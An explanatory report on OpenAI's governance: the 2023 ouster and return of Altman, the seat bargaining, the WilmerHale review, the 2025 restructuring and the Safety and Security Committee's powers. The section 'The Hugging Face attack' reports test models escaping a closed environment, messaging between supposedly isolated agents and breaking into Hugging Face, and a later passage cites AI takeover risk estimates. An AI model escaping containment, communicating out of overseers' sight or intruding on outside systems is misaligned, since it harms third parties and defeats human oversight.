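Altman probably wanted a friendlier board and knew that Toner's departure would help him get one. A friendlier board would have been a step towards board capture, whether or not he had planned further ahead. Gwern's guess that he wanted a permanent majority is plausible, but keeping that majority would have required years of votes from Sutskever, who was already looking for a way to dismiss him.

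## Why did the directors who removed Altman lose their seats within days?

After removing Altman and Brockman from the board on 17 November 2023, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner were its only members, so nobody else could vote on its membership. Nobody voted them out, but within five days three of them were set to leave because nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to quit, Microsoft had offered those employees jobs, and the directors had convinced very few people that Altman's dismissal was necessary.

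### From the dismissal to the deal

The directors told Mira Murati on Thursday evening that she would become interim chief executive the next day. On Friday, she warned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, with about $13 billion committed, and the board had not consulted it. By that night, Brockman, head of research Jakub Pachocki and a handful of other researchers had resigned from the company. The technology news site GeekWire pieced these events together from emails, texts and depositions in Musk's lawsuit.

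According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors soon heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup".

On Saturday, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the decision "was not made in response to malfeasance" or to the company's financial or safety practices. That evening, Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could register it as soon as the state office opened on Monday.

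Altman and Brockman were back in OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate. *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* (Chang, Ludlow and colleagues, 2023) reported that the directors had agreed in principle to step down but would not do so officially, and were vetting possible successors. Murati, Lightcap and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wanted them to resign. Instead, the directors replaced Murati that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would run a new research team at Microsoft.

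By Monday morning, employees were signing a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had written the memo against Altman, also signed. Murati texted Microsoft's Kevin Scott that they were "close to having the board resign".

The two sides agreed on a new board on Tuesday, 21 November. Altman would return as chief executive, and D'Angelo would be the only one of the four to stay. OpenAI confirmed the arrangement eight days later in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, which contains messages to staff from Altman and Taylor.

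### Why the threat to leave was credible

More than 750 employees eventually signed the letter. Field reports that they complained about the process the board had followed and its decision to replace Murati "against the best interests of the company".

Mass resignations are usually hard to organise, because each employee risks their income and would rather see others go first. Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk, because employees could expect to keep their colleagues and much of their wealth. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, including matching their pay and the shares they had not yet fully earned.

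They could probably also have resumed much of their work. On the day of the dismissal, Nadella (2023) reassured customers in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that Microsoft's long-term agreement with OpenAI gave it "full access to everything we need" for its products. At the trial, he said that Microsoft would still have had a stake in the technology if OpenAI had collapsed.

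Many employees also had money at stake in the next few weeks. Before the dismissal, OpenAI had been arranging for investors led by Thrive Capital to buy shares from its staff at a valuation of more than $80 billion. The company might have been valued at far less without Altman and perhaps without most of its researchers. The sale went through in early 2024, after his return.

It is impossible to say how many employees signed for the money, how many out of loyalty to Altman, and how many because they thought the board was wrecking the company. Some who signed might not have left, since signing carried little risk once most colleagues had done it, and the employees never had to carry out the threat. Nadella said that hiring them all was "definitely not my preferred thing", although he thought it better than losing them to competitors.

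OpenAI's investors had no vote on its directors. Since 2019, Microsoft had held a contractual right to block certain major decisions, such as a merger or a change to OpenAI's structure, but that right did not cover board seats. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, said the company had "zero voting rights" on the board. Investors could still decline to put in more money, or they could back Altman elsewhere. Chang and colleagues reported that he was considering starting a new company.

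Some investors also publicly attacked the directors. Vinod Khosla, an early backer, blamed their "religion of 'effective altruism'". Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence to decide how to do the most good, and they have put much of their effort into AI risk.

Witnesses disagree about how hard Nadella pushed. McCauley recalled that "Satya wanted to restore things to as they had been", while Nadella testified that he never demanded Altman's reinstatement, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. Both could be right, since Nadella could make his wishes clear without demanding anything, and an offer to hire the whole company put enough pressure on the board.

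The directors also faced personal pressure. Toner said a company lawyer told her that OpenAI might collapse, and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately. She called this an "intimidation tactic", according to *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023). Toner replied that even the company's destruction might be consistent with its mission.

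The lawyer's argument was weak if Toner reported it accurately, because a nonprofit's directors owe their loyalty to its purpose, not to investors. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify as an expert, said that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. But a charity's directors must also consider whether it will have the staff to pursue that mission afterwards.

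### What the board failed to explain

Nadella testified that he never received a specific reason for the dismissal beyond the board's brief public statement. He called the board's handling of it "amateur city" and speculated that some "jealousies" may have been behind it, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

OpenAI's executives were also frustrated. At one meeting, Murati and others said the executives would quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

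The journalist Ronan Farrow, who co-wrote a long investigation of Altman for The New Yorker, described the effect of this silence in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. Investors assumed that such a sudden dismissal must involve something like embezzlement or a sex crime. When they found nothing like that, many concluded that the board had no case. Its actual case was an accumulation of smaller incidents, which takes longer to explain and sounds less urgent. Farrow added that some former directors now accept that they received bad legal advice.

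The directors had at least one understandable reason to say little. Publishing the evidence would have exposed Murati, whom they had just put in charge, as the source of much of it.

The directors depended on Murati, and she did not help. Toner testified that Murati refused to stay on as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. In Toner's view, Murati's own support would have done that. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, and "she didn't realize ...". Murati never told her team how much her complaints had contributed to Altman's dismissal.

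### The bargain over seats

Altman's supporters could not force the directors out. After Sutskever changed his mind, three of the four directors (D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner) still opposed Altman's return. As a majority, they could have kept appointing directors and chief executives for as long as they agreed with one another. If all four had resigned at once, the nonprofit would have had no directors and no obvious way to elect any. So Altman needed the people who had dismissed him to choose their successors before they left.

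This gave the directors something to bargain with, and the talks were mainly about who would sit on the board. A small first board would choose a larger one, so whoever controlled the first would shape the boards that followed. *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (Meyer, 2023) cites a report by The Verge that Altman and Microsoft both wanted seats on the larger board.

On Sunday night, D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to accept what Altman called a "configuration". Altman told Murati that he and Nadella had already turned it down. By Tuesday, Altman was telling Nadella that a board of five looked likely. Later that day, he proposed a board of three:

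- Bret Taylor, the former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who would also handle the investigation into Altman's dismissal
- Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary
- D'Angelo

Altman would be chief executive but not a director.

Smith objected to Summers. "Your future would be decided by Larry," he wrote to Altman, adding that Summers was smart "but so mercurial" and too risky a choice. Taylor had known Altman for a long time, and D'Angelo had just voted to dismiss him. If they disagreed about Altman, Summers would have the deciding vote on the three-person board, as Smith warned.

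Altman replied that he would accept Summers after talking to him. He wrote "it's bullshit but i want to save this" and asked whether the Microsoft executives could live with it. Nadella asked for Summers's phone number.

### How much say did Microsoft have?

The messages first became public with the names of unsuccessful candidates blacked out. At the trial in May 2026, Musk's lawyers introduced a version that revealed many of those names, and GeekWire described it. The table lists the clearest reactions.

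| Candidate | Background | Reaction from Microsoft | On the board by March 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene | Former head of Google Cloud | "Strong, strong no" from Scott; Nadella also objected | No |
| Bing Gordon | Venture capitalist, long on Amazon's board | Suggested by Scott, opposed by Nadella | No |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Suggested by Nadella | Yes |
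| Ursula Burns | Former head of Xerox | Suggested by Nadella | No |
| Belinda Johnson | Former chief operating officer of Airbnb | "Great", according to Scott; Nadella liked the message | No |
| Anne Sweeney | Former president of Disney-ABC Television Group | Suggested by Smith | No |
| Leslie Kilgore | Former marketing chief of Netflix | Suggested by Smith, supported by Scott | No |
| Larry Summers | Former US Treasury secretary | "Too risky", according to Smith | Yes |

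Scott listed six more people, including a former chief executive of LinkedIn, and jokingly offered to quit Microsoft for six months and do the job himself.

Nadella testified that he opposed Greene and Gordon because of their ties to Google and Amazon, which compete with Microsoft in AI. That is a commercial reason for keeping someone off a charity's board. Musk's lawyers argued that the messages showed how much influence Microsoft had over the nonprofit, though it had no formal role in governing it. Nadella answered, as GeekWire also reported, that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it.

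The American Bazaar reported from the trial that Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 board candidates and that OpenAI initially selected none of the ones Microsoft preferred. Nadella replied "None" when asked what Microsoft could have done if OpenAI ignored its recommendations.

The messages support that report. Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo were not among the people Microsoft's executives are known to have put forward, and Summers joined despite Smith's doubts. But the word "initially" limits the report, and Desmond-Hellmann joined less than four months later. Her experience alone could explain her selection, so her arrival does not prove that Nadella secured her seat.

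Microsoft also had influence through its objections, which a count of its successful suggestions misses. Neither of the two people Nadella opposed joined the board, and Altman asked Microsoft's executives to accept the final three before the deal was done. The new board also gave Microsoft a nonvoting observer. Microsoft could not choose the directors, but it probably could have stopped a candidate it strongly disliked, because Altman could take a job there if the talks failed.

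### Was it a takeover?

Altman did not get everything he wanted. Neither he nor Brockman returned to the board, while D'Angelo, whom Altman had tried to remove in April, kept his seat. According to Farrow, the outgoing directors also insisted on an investigation as a condition of leaving. Altman probably would not have agreed to an inquiry into himself, or written that the arrangement was "bullshit", if he had completely controlled the outcome.

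Still, Altman gained a great deal. Four of the six directors on the old board had been willing to dismiss him, but only one of the three on the new board had voted to do so. Altman had suggested Taylor as a director before the crisis, and Taylor's name had been on the list since the first weekend. Taylor and Summers were about to supervise Altman when he thanked them, among others, in his 29 November message to staff for having "put their lives on hold" to support the mission during the crisis.

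Toner and McCauley had spent months trying to add an AI safety expert to the board. After they lost their seats, none of the board's three directors specialised in the subject. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested for the board had a safety background, Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem and thought the board needed "the right sort of maturity".

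Under the resulting compromise, the chief executive helped choose the people who would oversee him. The outgoing directors could reject his candidates, so this was not full board capture. But they could use that power only once, and the new board would make every later appointment without them.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed a special committee to oversee the investigation. D'Angelo, who would be a witness, was not on it. On 8 December, the committee hired WilmerHale, a large American law firm. Its lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors and OpenAI executives.

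OpenAI published a summary of the findings on 8 March 2024. It contained something for each side:

- A breakdown in trust between the former board and Altman had led to the dismissal.
- The board's public statement of 17 November had accurately described its decision and its reasons.
- The directors had not acted because of worries about product safety, security, how fast OpenAI was developing its technology, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners.
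- The directors had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.
- They had expected to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that they would destabilise the company.
- They had acted within their "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

Taylor told reporters the review also found that the former board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

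The finding about safety seems to conflict with McCauley's later testimony, in which she agreed that Altman's statements about safety reviews had contributed to the decision. The two are easier to reconcile if the directors were concerned about whether Altman had told them the truth about the reviews, not whether a particular model was dangerous. In December 2023, Toner had described the dismissal as a matter of trust. But a board that cannot rely on what its chief executive tells it about safety has a safety problem, even if no product has yet caused harm.

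The last finding has limited weight because OpenAI's original bylaws let the board dismiss a chief executive without cause, so nobody had to show that Altman's removal was mandatory. The summary does not address whether it was reasonable, which is the more useful question.

The summary also does not address whether Altman had lied to the directors. It confirms that they had lost trust in him but does not evaluate the incidents that caused this. Someone who read only the summary could not tell whether the board had uncovered serious deception or misunderstood ordinary conversations.

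OpenAI did not publish a full report, and WilmerHale may not have written one. Farrow said he had confirmed that the firm delivered its findings only in oral briefings. He contrasted this with its investigations of fraud at Enron and WorldCom, which led to published reports hundreds of pages long.

Altman told Farrow he believed everyone who joined the board afterwards had received a briefing. Farrow said a person with direct knowledge called this a lie, but he allowed that Altman might have been misinformed. If later directors did not hear the findings, they had to judge their chief executive with less information than the two people who cleared him.

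A company may have good reasons not to put an investigation's findings in writing. Witnesses may speak more freely, and opponents in a lawsuit will find less to use. OpenAI could expect more lawsuits, since Musk had filed his first a week before the review ended. But an oral briefing leaves later directors and courts with little to check.

The timing also limited what the review could change. Altman had been back in charge since November, and almost all of his staff supported him. If WilmerHale had found that he deserved to be dismissed, Taylor and Summers would have risked the same revolt that had just defeated the previous board by dismissing him. They may have weighed the evidence fairly, but they had a strong reason to hope it would favour Altman.

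### Altman's return to the board

OpenAI announced Altman's return to the board on the same day as the findings. Three new directors joined with him: Desmond-Hellmann; Nicole Seligman, formerly the top lawyer at Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Brockman stayed on as OpenAI's president, but the announcement did not list him among the directors.

The board now had seven members and needed four votes to dismiss its chief executive. If Altman voted against his own dismissal, four of the other six would have to support it, and only one of them, D'Angelo, had voted to remove him before.

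The newcomers had run or advised large organisations and had no public record of siding with Altman against the former board, so there is little basis for calling them his allies. Their experience was in health, law and business. Like the three directors who elected them, none specialised in AI safety. The board promised a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and a committee on OpenAI's mission. These measures could help directors learn about problems sooner, but they did not change who could choose or remove a director.

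### Bad handling or an impossible position?

One explanation for the directors' defeat is that they made a lawful decision and carried it out badly. WilmerHale's findings support this, and so does Sutskever's testimony that the process was rushed. Some investors who fought for Altman later told Farrow they would have been more concerned if they had known the full allegations. A better-prepared board could have questioned Altman first, briefed Microsoft and published a fuller statement. The directors also replaced their interim chief executive after two days, which gave employees another reason to doubt them.

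Yet the people who knew most about the complaints did not stand by the board either. On Sunday night, Murati texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive, but she was still the first to sign the letter. Sutskever had spent months gathering evidence, but he also signed it and later voted for Altman's return, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Both knew the board's reasons but seem to have decided that losing the company was worse than keeping Altman. On Monday, Murati asked Nadella for a public show of support because she feared losing researchers to Google DeepMind or Musk.

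This supports the other explanation, that no board could have kept its seats once the staff and the largest investor were able to leave together. The directors had the legal right to stay, but they might soon have governed a company with almost no staff. Toner's argument that the mission could justify OpenAI's destruction would have been stronger if the work had stopped with the company. But the same people would have continued it at Microsoft, whose board had no charitable mission, and that was probably the directors' best reason to settle.

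But a different board might have won. The threat to leave depended on Microsoft's offer and on executives who had united against the board by the end of the first weekend. If Murati had publicly defended the decision on Friday, some employees would probably have waited to hear more. Nadella might have waited too if he had seen evidence suggesting that Altman was a risky hire. Even if Altman had still returned, a board with some support could have bargained for more seats or for a written report.

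Better handling would have improved the directors' chances, though perhaps not enough to keep Altman out. Most of all, they needed a successor whom the staff would follow and who had firmly committed before the vote. To get that commitment, they would have had to confide in more people for longer, and Sutskever had kept the plan secret because he was sure Altman would stop it if he found out.

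## Who controls the seats at OpenAI now?

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, decide who sits on the commercial company's board and appear to choose their own successors. Sam Altman is one of the eleven directors. The restructuring of October 2025 put the company, with its own board, under the Foundation and gave two attorneys general some oversight of the arrangement, but nobody outside the Foundation got a vote on who its directors are.

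### The chain of appointment

OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it proposed that a public benefit corporation run the business while the nonprofit gave money to health care, education and science, according to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers and campaigners who opposed the change. Other nonprofits and labour leaders petitioned California's attorney general to step in. OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025. Ten days later, its lawyers still argued in the *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus.

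OpenAI also had a defensive reason to keep the nonprofit in charge. *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025) reported that in February 2025 the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover bid by Elon Musk. Such rights keep out a hostile buyer, but they also protect whoever controls the nonprofit.

Under the current structure, the Foundation's board elects its own members, the Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, and those directors appoint the chief executive.

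The first link is the least documented because the Foundation's current bylaws do not appear to be public. Under the 2016 bylaws, the directors were the nonprofit's only members, so they elected and removed one another by majority vote. The Foundation may have since changed the required majority, but nothing in its agreements with the attorneys general gives anyone outside the board a vote on its directors.

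The second link depends on Class N shares, which only the Foundation holds. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed with OpenAI the day before the restructuring, these shares give the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. They also give the board power to remove directors, but not sole power. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI Group's charter also lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months.

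Stockholders would find it hard to remove directors against the Foundation's wishes. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the equity and Microsoft about 27%. If votes are proportional to equity, stockholders would need about 90% of the shares the Foundation doesn't own, which they could not reach without Microsoft. If they succeeded, the Foundation would fill the empty seats.

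Class N is separate from the Foundation's 26% stake, so the Foundation could sell every ordinary share and still choose the whole board, as Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Bracy belongs to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organisations that wants investors to hear about such risks before OpenAI Group lists its stock.

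The Foundation also controls changes to these rules. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to alter the mission, issue more Class N shares, create most other kinds of stock that vote on directors, or change the charter or bylaws in ways that harm Class N in particular. Nobody can take the Class N shares from the Foundation without its consent, but the Foundation's board may give them up. The California agreement guarantees these approval rights and the Foundation's power to appoint directors only as long as the Foundation keeps the shares.

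### What the attorneys general secured

California's attorney general supervises charities that operate there. Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Neither approved the restructuring outright. They agreed not to object, on conditions that include the following:

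- OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions.
- A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, and only independent directors may sit on its audit, pay and nominating committees.
- The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) stays with the Foundation. It can require safety measures or halt a release even when a model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
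- The SSC's chair may not be a director of OpenAI Group but may observe its board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- Within a year, a second Foundation director must also stay off OpenAI Group's board.
- Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on the different duties they owe to each.
- OpenAI Group must report publicly every year on its progress towards the mission.

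The Foundation must also give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for OpenAI Group, or a charter amendment that would end its sole right to appoint directors. The notice gives the attorney general time to hire experts at the Foundation's expense and go to court, but not the power to veto the change.

These conditions mostly govern OpenAI Group's board, but control lies with the Foundation, which appoints that board's directors. OpenAI Group must have an independent majority on its board and an independent nominating committee. The California agreement requires neither at the Foundation and leaves open how the Foundation finds its own new directors.

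The independence rule also leaves room for discretion. Employees and managers can't qualify as independent, but OpenAI Group's board decides for itself whether any other relationship could compromise a director's judgement.

California can enforce its agreement in the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's consent. Delaware's attorney general can also sue. Employees and the public did not sign either agreement, so they probably cannot enforce them. Stockholders might be able to sue over a breach of OpenAI Group's charter, but those who bought shares for profit have little reason to object that directors neglected safety unless an accident costs them money.

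By July 2026 California's attorney general had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, in reply to a public records request from Bracy's coalition.

### Who sits on the boards

The nonprofit's board had seven members after Altman rejoined it in March 2024. Two of them have since left. Fidji Simo took a management job under Altman at OpenAI in 2025, and Larry Summers resigned that November. The table lists the directors after the most recent appointment, in September 2026. All of them sit on the Foundation's board.

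| Director | Background | Joined | Also on OpenAI Group's board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | 2018 | Yes |
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce | November 2023 | Yes |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | March 2024, after his removal in 2023 | Yes |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | March 2024 | Yes |
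| Nicole Seligman | Former top lawyer at Sony | March 2024 | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | June 2024 | Yes |
| Zico Kolter | Machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University | August 2024 | No, observer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | January 2025 | Yes |
| David Vélez | Founder and chief executive of the digital bank Nubank | July 2026 | Yes |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY | July 2026 | Yes |
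| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | September 2026 | No, observer |

Nine of the eleven directors therefore sit on both boards. The Foundation mostly appoints its own board members as OpenAI Group's directors, so most of the people who review OpenAI Group's conduct also took part in it. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and helps advance the mission and commercial success together. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, was less comfortable with it and told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

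Christiano's appointment, made about seven weeks before the deadline, seems intended to meet the condition about a second Foundation-only director. It clearly meets Delaware's version, which requires two such directors. California's agreement refers to "at least one current" director besides the SSC's chair, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed it. If "current" means serving in October 2025, one of the directors from that time should have left OpenAI Group's board instead. That would have reduced the overlap between the two boards, while adding Christiano left all nine dual directors in place.

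Vélez and Vince joined the board while OpenAI was considering a stock market listing as soon as 2027. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interpreted their appointment as preparation for the listing. Not For Private Gain (2026) objected that both men run companies that are large OpenAI customers, and argued that most of the directors have business ties that could affect their judgement when OpenAI's mission and revenue conflict. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI.

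Such ties may bias a director towards OpenAI's commercial success, but they don't necessarily make the director loyal to Altman. A bank's chief executive already has a job, and might be quicker than a safety researcher to dismiss Altman if he put the listing at risk.

### Nine out of ten

Altman's board scores close to the maximum on the usual measure of co-option, the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. Nine of the ten other directors (90%) joined after Altman became chief executive in 2019. The median in Coles and colleagues' sample of listed companies was about 44%. Counting from Altman's return in November 2023 gives the same result, because D'Angelo is the only other director who was on the board before then. The figure falls to eight of ten if Taylor is not counted as a later arrival, since he joined under the same deal that brought Altman back. On OpenAI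 Group's board, it is seven of eight from either date, or six of eight if Taylor is not counted.

The number is this high mostly because the 2023 dispute emptied the board. Anyone who had run OpenAI since that November would have a similar score, whether they had picked every director or none. The measure also doesn't distinguish between the directors. Christiano, one of the safety specialists the old board considered in 2023, counts as co-opted just as Vince does.

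OpenAI has not disclosed who suggested each new director or whether the board ever turned down a candidate Altman wanted. If OpenAI Group lists its stock in the United States, it will have to disclose who recommended its new independent directors, but that rule would not apply to the Foundation.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The board created the SSC in May 2024 with Taylor as chair and Altman, D'Angelo and Seligman as the other members (OpenAI, 2024). Nakasone joined in June and Kolter in August. Altman left in September, when the board made Kolter the chair and set out the committee's authority in a written consent. OpenAI has not published the consent, though the California agreement relies on it to define what the committee can do.

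The Foundation's board appoints the members of the Safety and Security Committee and, if it still follows the old bylaws or the usual Delaware rules, can remove them by majority vote. OpenAI's agreement with California requires advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but not of changes to its membership. The agreement guaranteed Kolter the chair only on the day the restructuring closed. A majority of the Foundation's directors could replace him with any fellow director who isn't on OpenAI Group's board. They might first have to tell Delaware's attorney general, who is entitled to notice of "significant changes in corporate governance".

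Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, so he owes OpenAI Group no duty as a director and its investors cannot vote him out. He has no such protection from the nine colleagues who sit on both boards, including the chief executive, whose products he reviews.

The SSC has used its power to delay releases. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee's requests for more data had held up a release on many other occasions. He said there had been no pushback. There is no public case of the committee permanently blocking a model, and OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed, for how long or why.

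A lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything very expensive. Cancelling a flagship product would test Kolter's position very differently from a delay of a few days.

#### The Hugging Face attack

A power over releases does little to prevent harm that happens before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team had noticed as early as May that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required".

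The SSC's formal authority covers these incidents, because it oversees safety practices in both the development and release of models and can require safety measures at either stage. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. If the staff closest to the agents missed the significance of what they saw, a committee of part-time directors could hardly have caught it from summaries. OpenAI said the SSC would oversee the investigation afterwards. As of September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, according to Сизов.

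The committee may also lack staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to support its oversight of OpenAI Group, although it has hired people to give away money. When asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, Taylor called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the commercial company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This was odd coming from the chair of both boards, since the attorneys general had insisted on a safety role for the Foundation only months before.

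Leaving the committee without staff is as much the Foundation's choice as OpenAI Group's, because the Foundation could get staff for it. OpenAI Group must provide the staff and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

The Foundation's financial interests may also discourage caution. The Foundation owns a warrant, a right to receive more shares, that pays out if OpenAI Group's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the SSC towards speed. The effect on individual directors is probably small, because the shares would go to the charity, not to them.

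#### What Christiano adds

Christiano is the committee's second specialist in AI safety. He worked at OpenAI until 2021 and helped invent a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated a 4% risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

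In November, while a sitting director, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%. He said of the algorithm work under way at AI labs, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Altman tried to remove Toner from the board over a much milder paper in 2023. There is no public sign that anyone has tried to remove Christiano.

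A board that Altman fully controlled would have had little reason to elect him. But he has only one of the board's eleven votes. If the Safety and Security Committee tried to halt OpenAI's own algorithm research, it would first have to establish that this was a "safety and security" decision, a term OpenAI has not publicly defined.

### What Musk's lawsuit left undecided

Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying the charity he had helped to found and fund. He wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of the restructuring, and the removal of Altman and Greg Brockman. OpenAI answered that he mainly wanted to weaken a competitor of xAI. It also told the court in April 2026 that his request for Altman's removal raised a host of new issues just weeks before the trial, according to Perlman (2026), in *OpenAI Says Musk Remedy Shift Leaves 'No Case Left To Try'*.

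OpenAI won the verdict in May because Musk had brought his claims too late. The verdict did not settle whether the restructuring was faithful to the charity's purpose or whether the Foundation really controls OpenAI Group, so OpenAI cannot fairly say that a court has approved its structure.

Even a complete victory for Musk might have changed less than it seemed. If the judge had removed Altman, the existing directors would presumably have chosen the next chief executive. Reversing the restructuring would have restored the nonprofit's fuller control over the business, but the same people would have remained in charge of the nonprofit.

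The trial revealed a rule that matters more to Altman's position than the verdict does. Under bylaws OpenAI Group adopted in October 2025, only a two-thirds vote of its nonemployee directors can dismiss the chief executive, according to an analysis by David Schizer, the law professor who testified as Musk's paid expert. Before the restructuring, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), an item in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, summarised his findings.

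The newsletter also reported that Altman would need the support of only two other directors to keep his job. That would be true only if his own vote counted. In a vote that excludes him, he would need three, because OpenAI Group had six nonemployee directors at the time and four could dismiss him.

The two readings now require the same number of votes. With Vélez and Vince, OpenAI Group has eight nonemployee directors, and two thirds of eight rounds up to six. Two thirds of all nine directors is also six. Either way, Altman survives if three other directors support him.

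### Could this board dismiss Altman?

It could, and there are two ways to do it.

| Route | Who votes | Votes needed to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group's board dismisses him | Eight nonemployee directors | 6 |
| The Foundation first changes OpenAI Group's board | Eleven directors, including Altman | 6, if a simple majority is enough |

The indirect route is easier because Kolter and Christiano can vote at the Foundation but not at OpenAI Group. Suppose they and four of the dual directors want Altman to go, while the other four and Altman himself disagree. A vote to dismiss him at OpenAI Group would split four to four and fail. At the Foundation, his opponents would win six to five. They could then use Class N to remove two of his supporters from OpenAI Group's board. His four opponents there would then make up two thirds of the six remaining nonemployee directors, enough to dismiss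 him.

The two-thirds rule therefore protects Altman much better from OpenAI Group's board than from a determined majority of the Foundation's board. It would still slow that majority down and force it to remove colleagues as well as the chief executive, which would look much worse to staff and investors. Six votes at the Foundation would also be enough for Altman and five allies to replace Kolter as the SSC's chair and probably vote Christiano off the board.

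Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), written when OpenAI dropped its first restructuring plan, concluded that the events of November 2023 could recur in theory, but that Altman had made this "extremely unlikely" by gaining much tighter control of the nonprofit's board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* similarly says the Foundation's directors largely defer to him. OpenAI, by contrast, claims "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today".

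The journalists were probably right about the board of 2025, but nobody outside has seen how its directors vote, and directors can defer to Altman without being controlled by him. Kolter's delays and Christiano's appointment are both hard to reconcile with a board that does only what Altman wants. Not For Private Gain offers a more careful criticism, accepting that the powers exist but arguing that they mean little if most of the directors who hold them are loyal to the commercial company. In that case, Class N would mainly protect those directors from large investors such as Microsoft.

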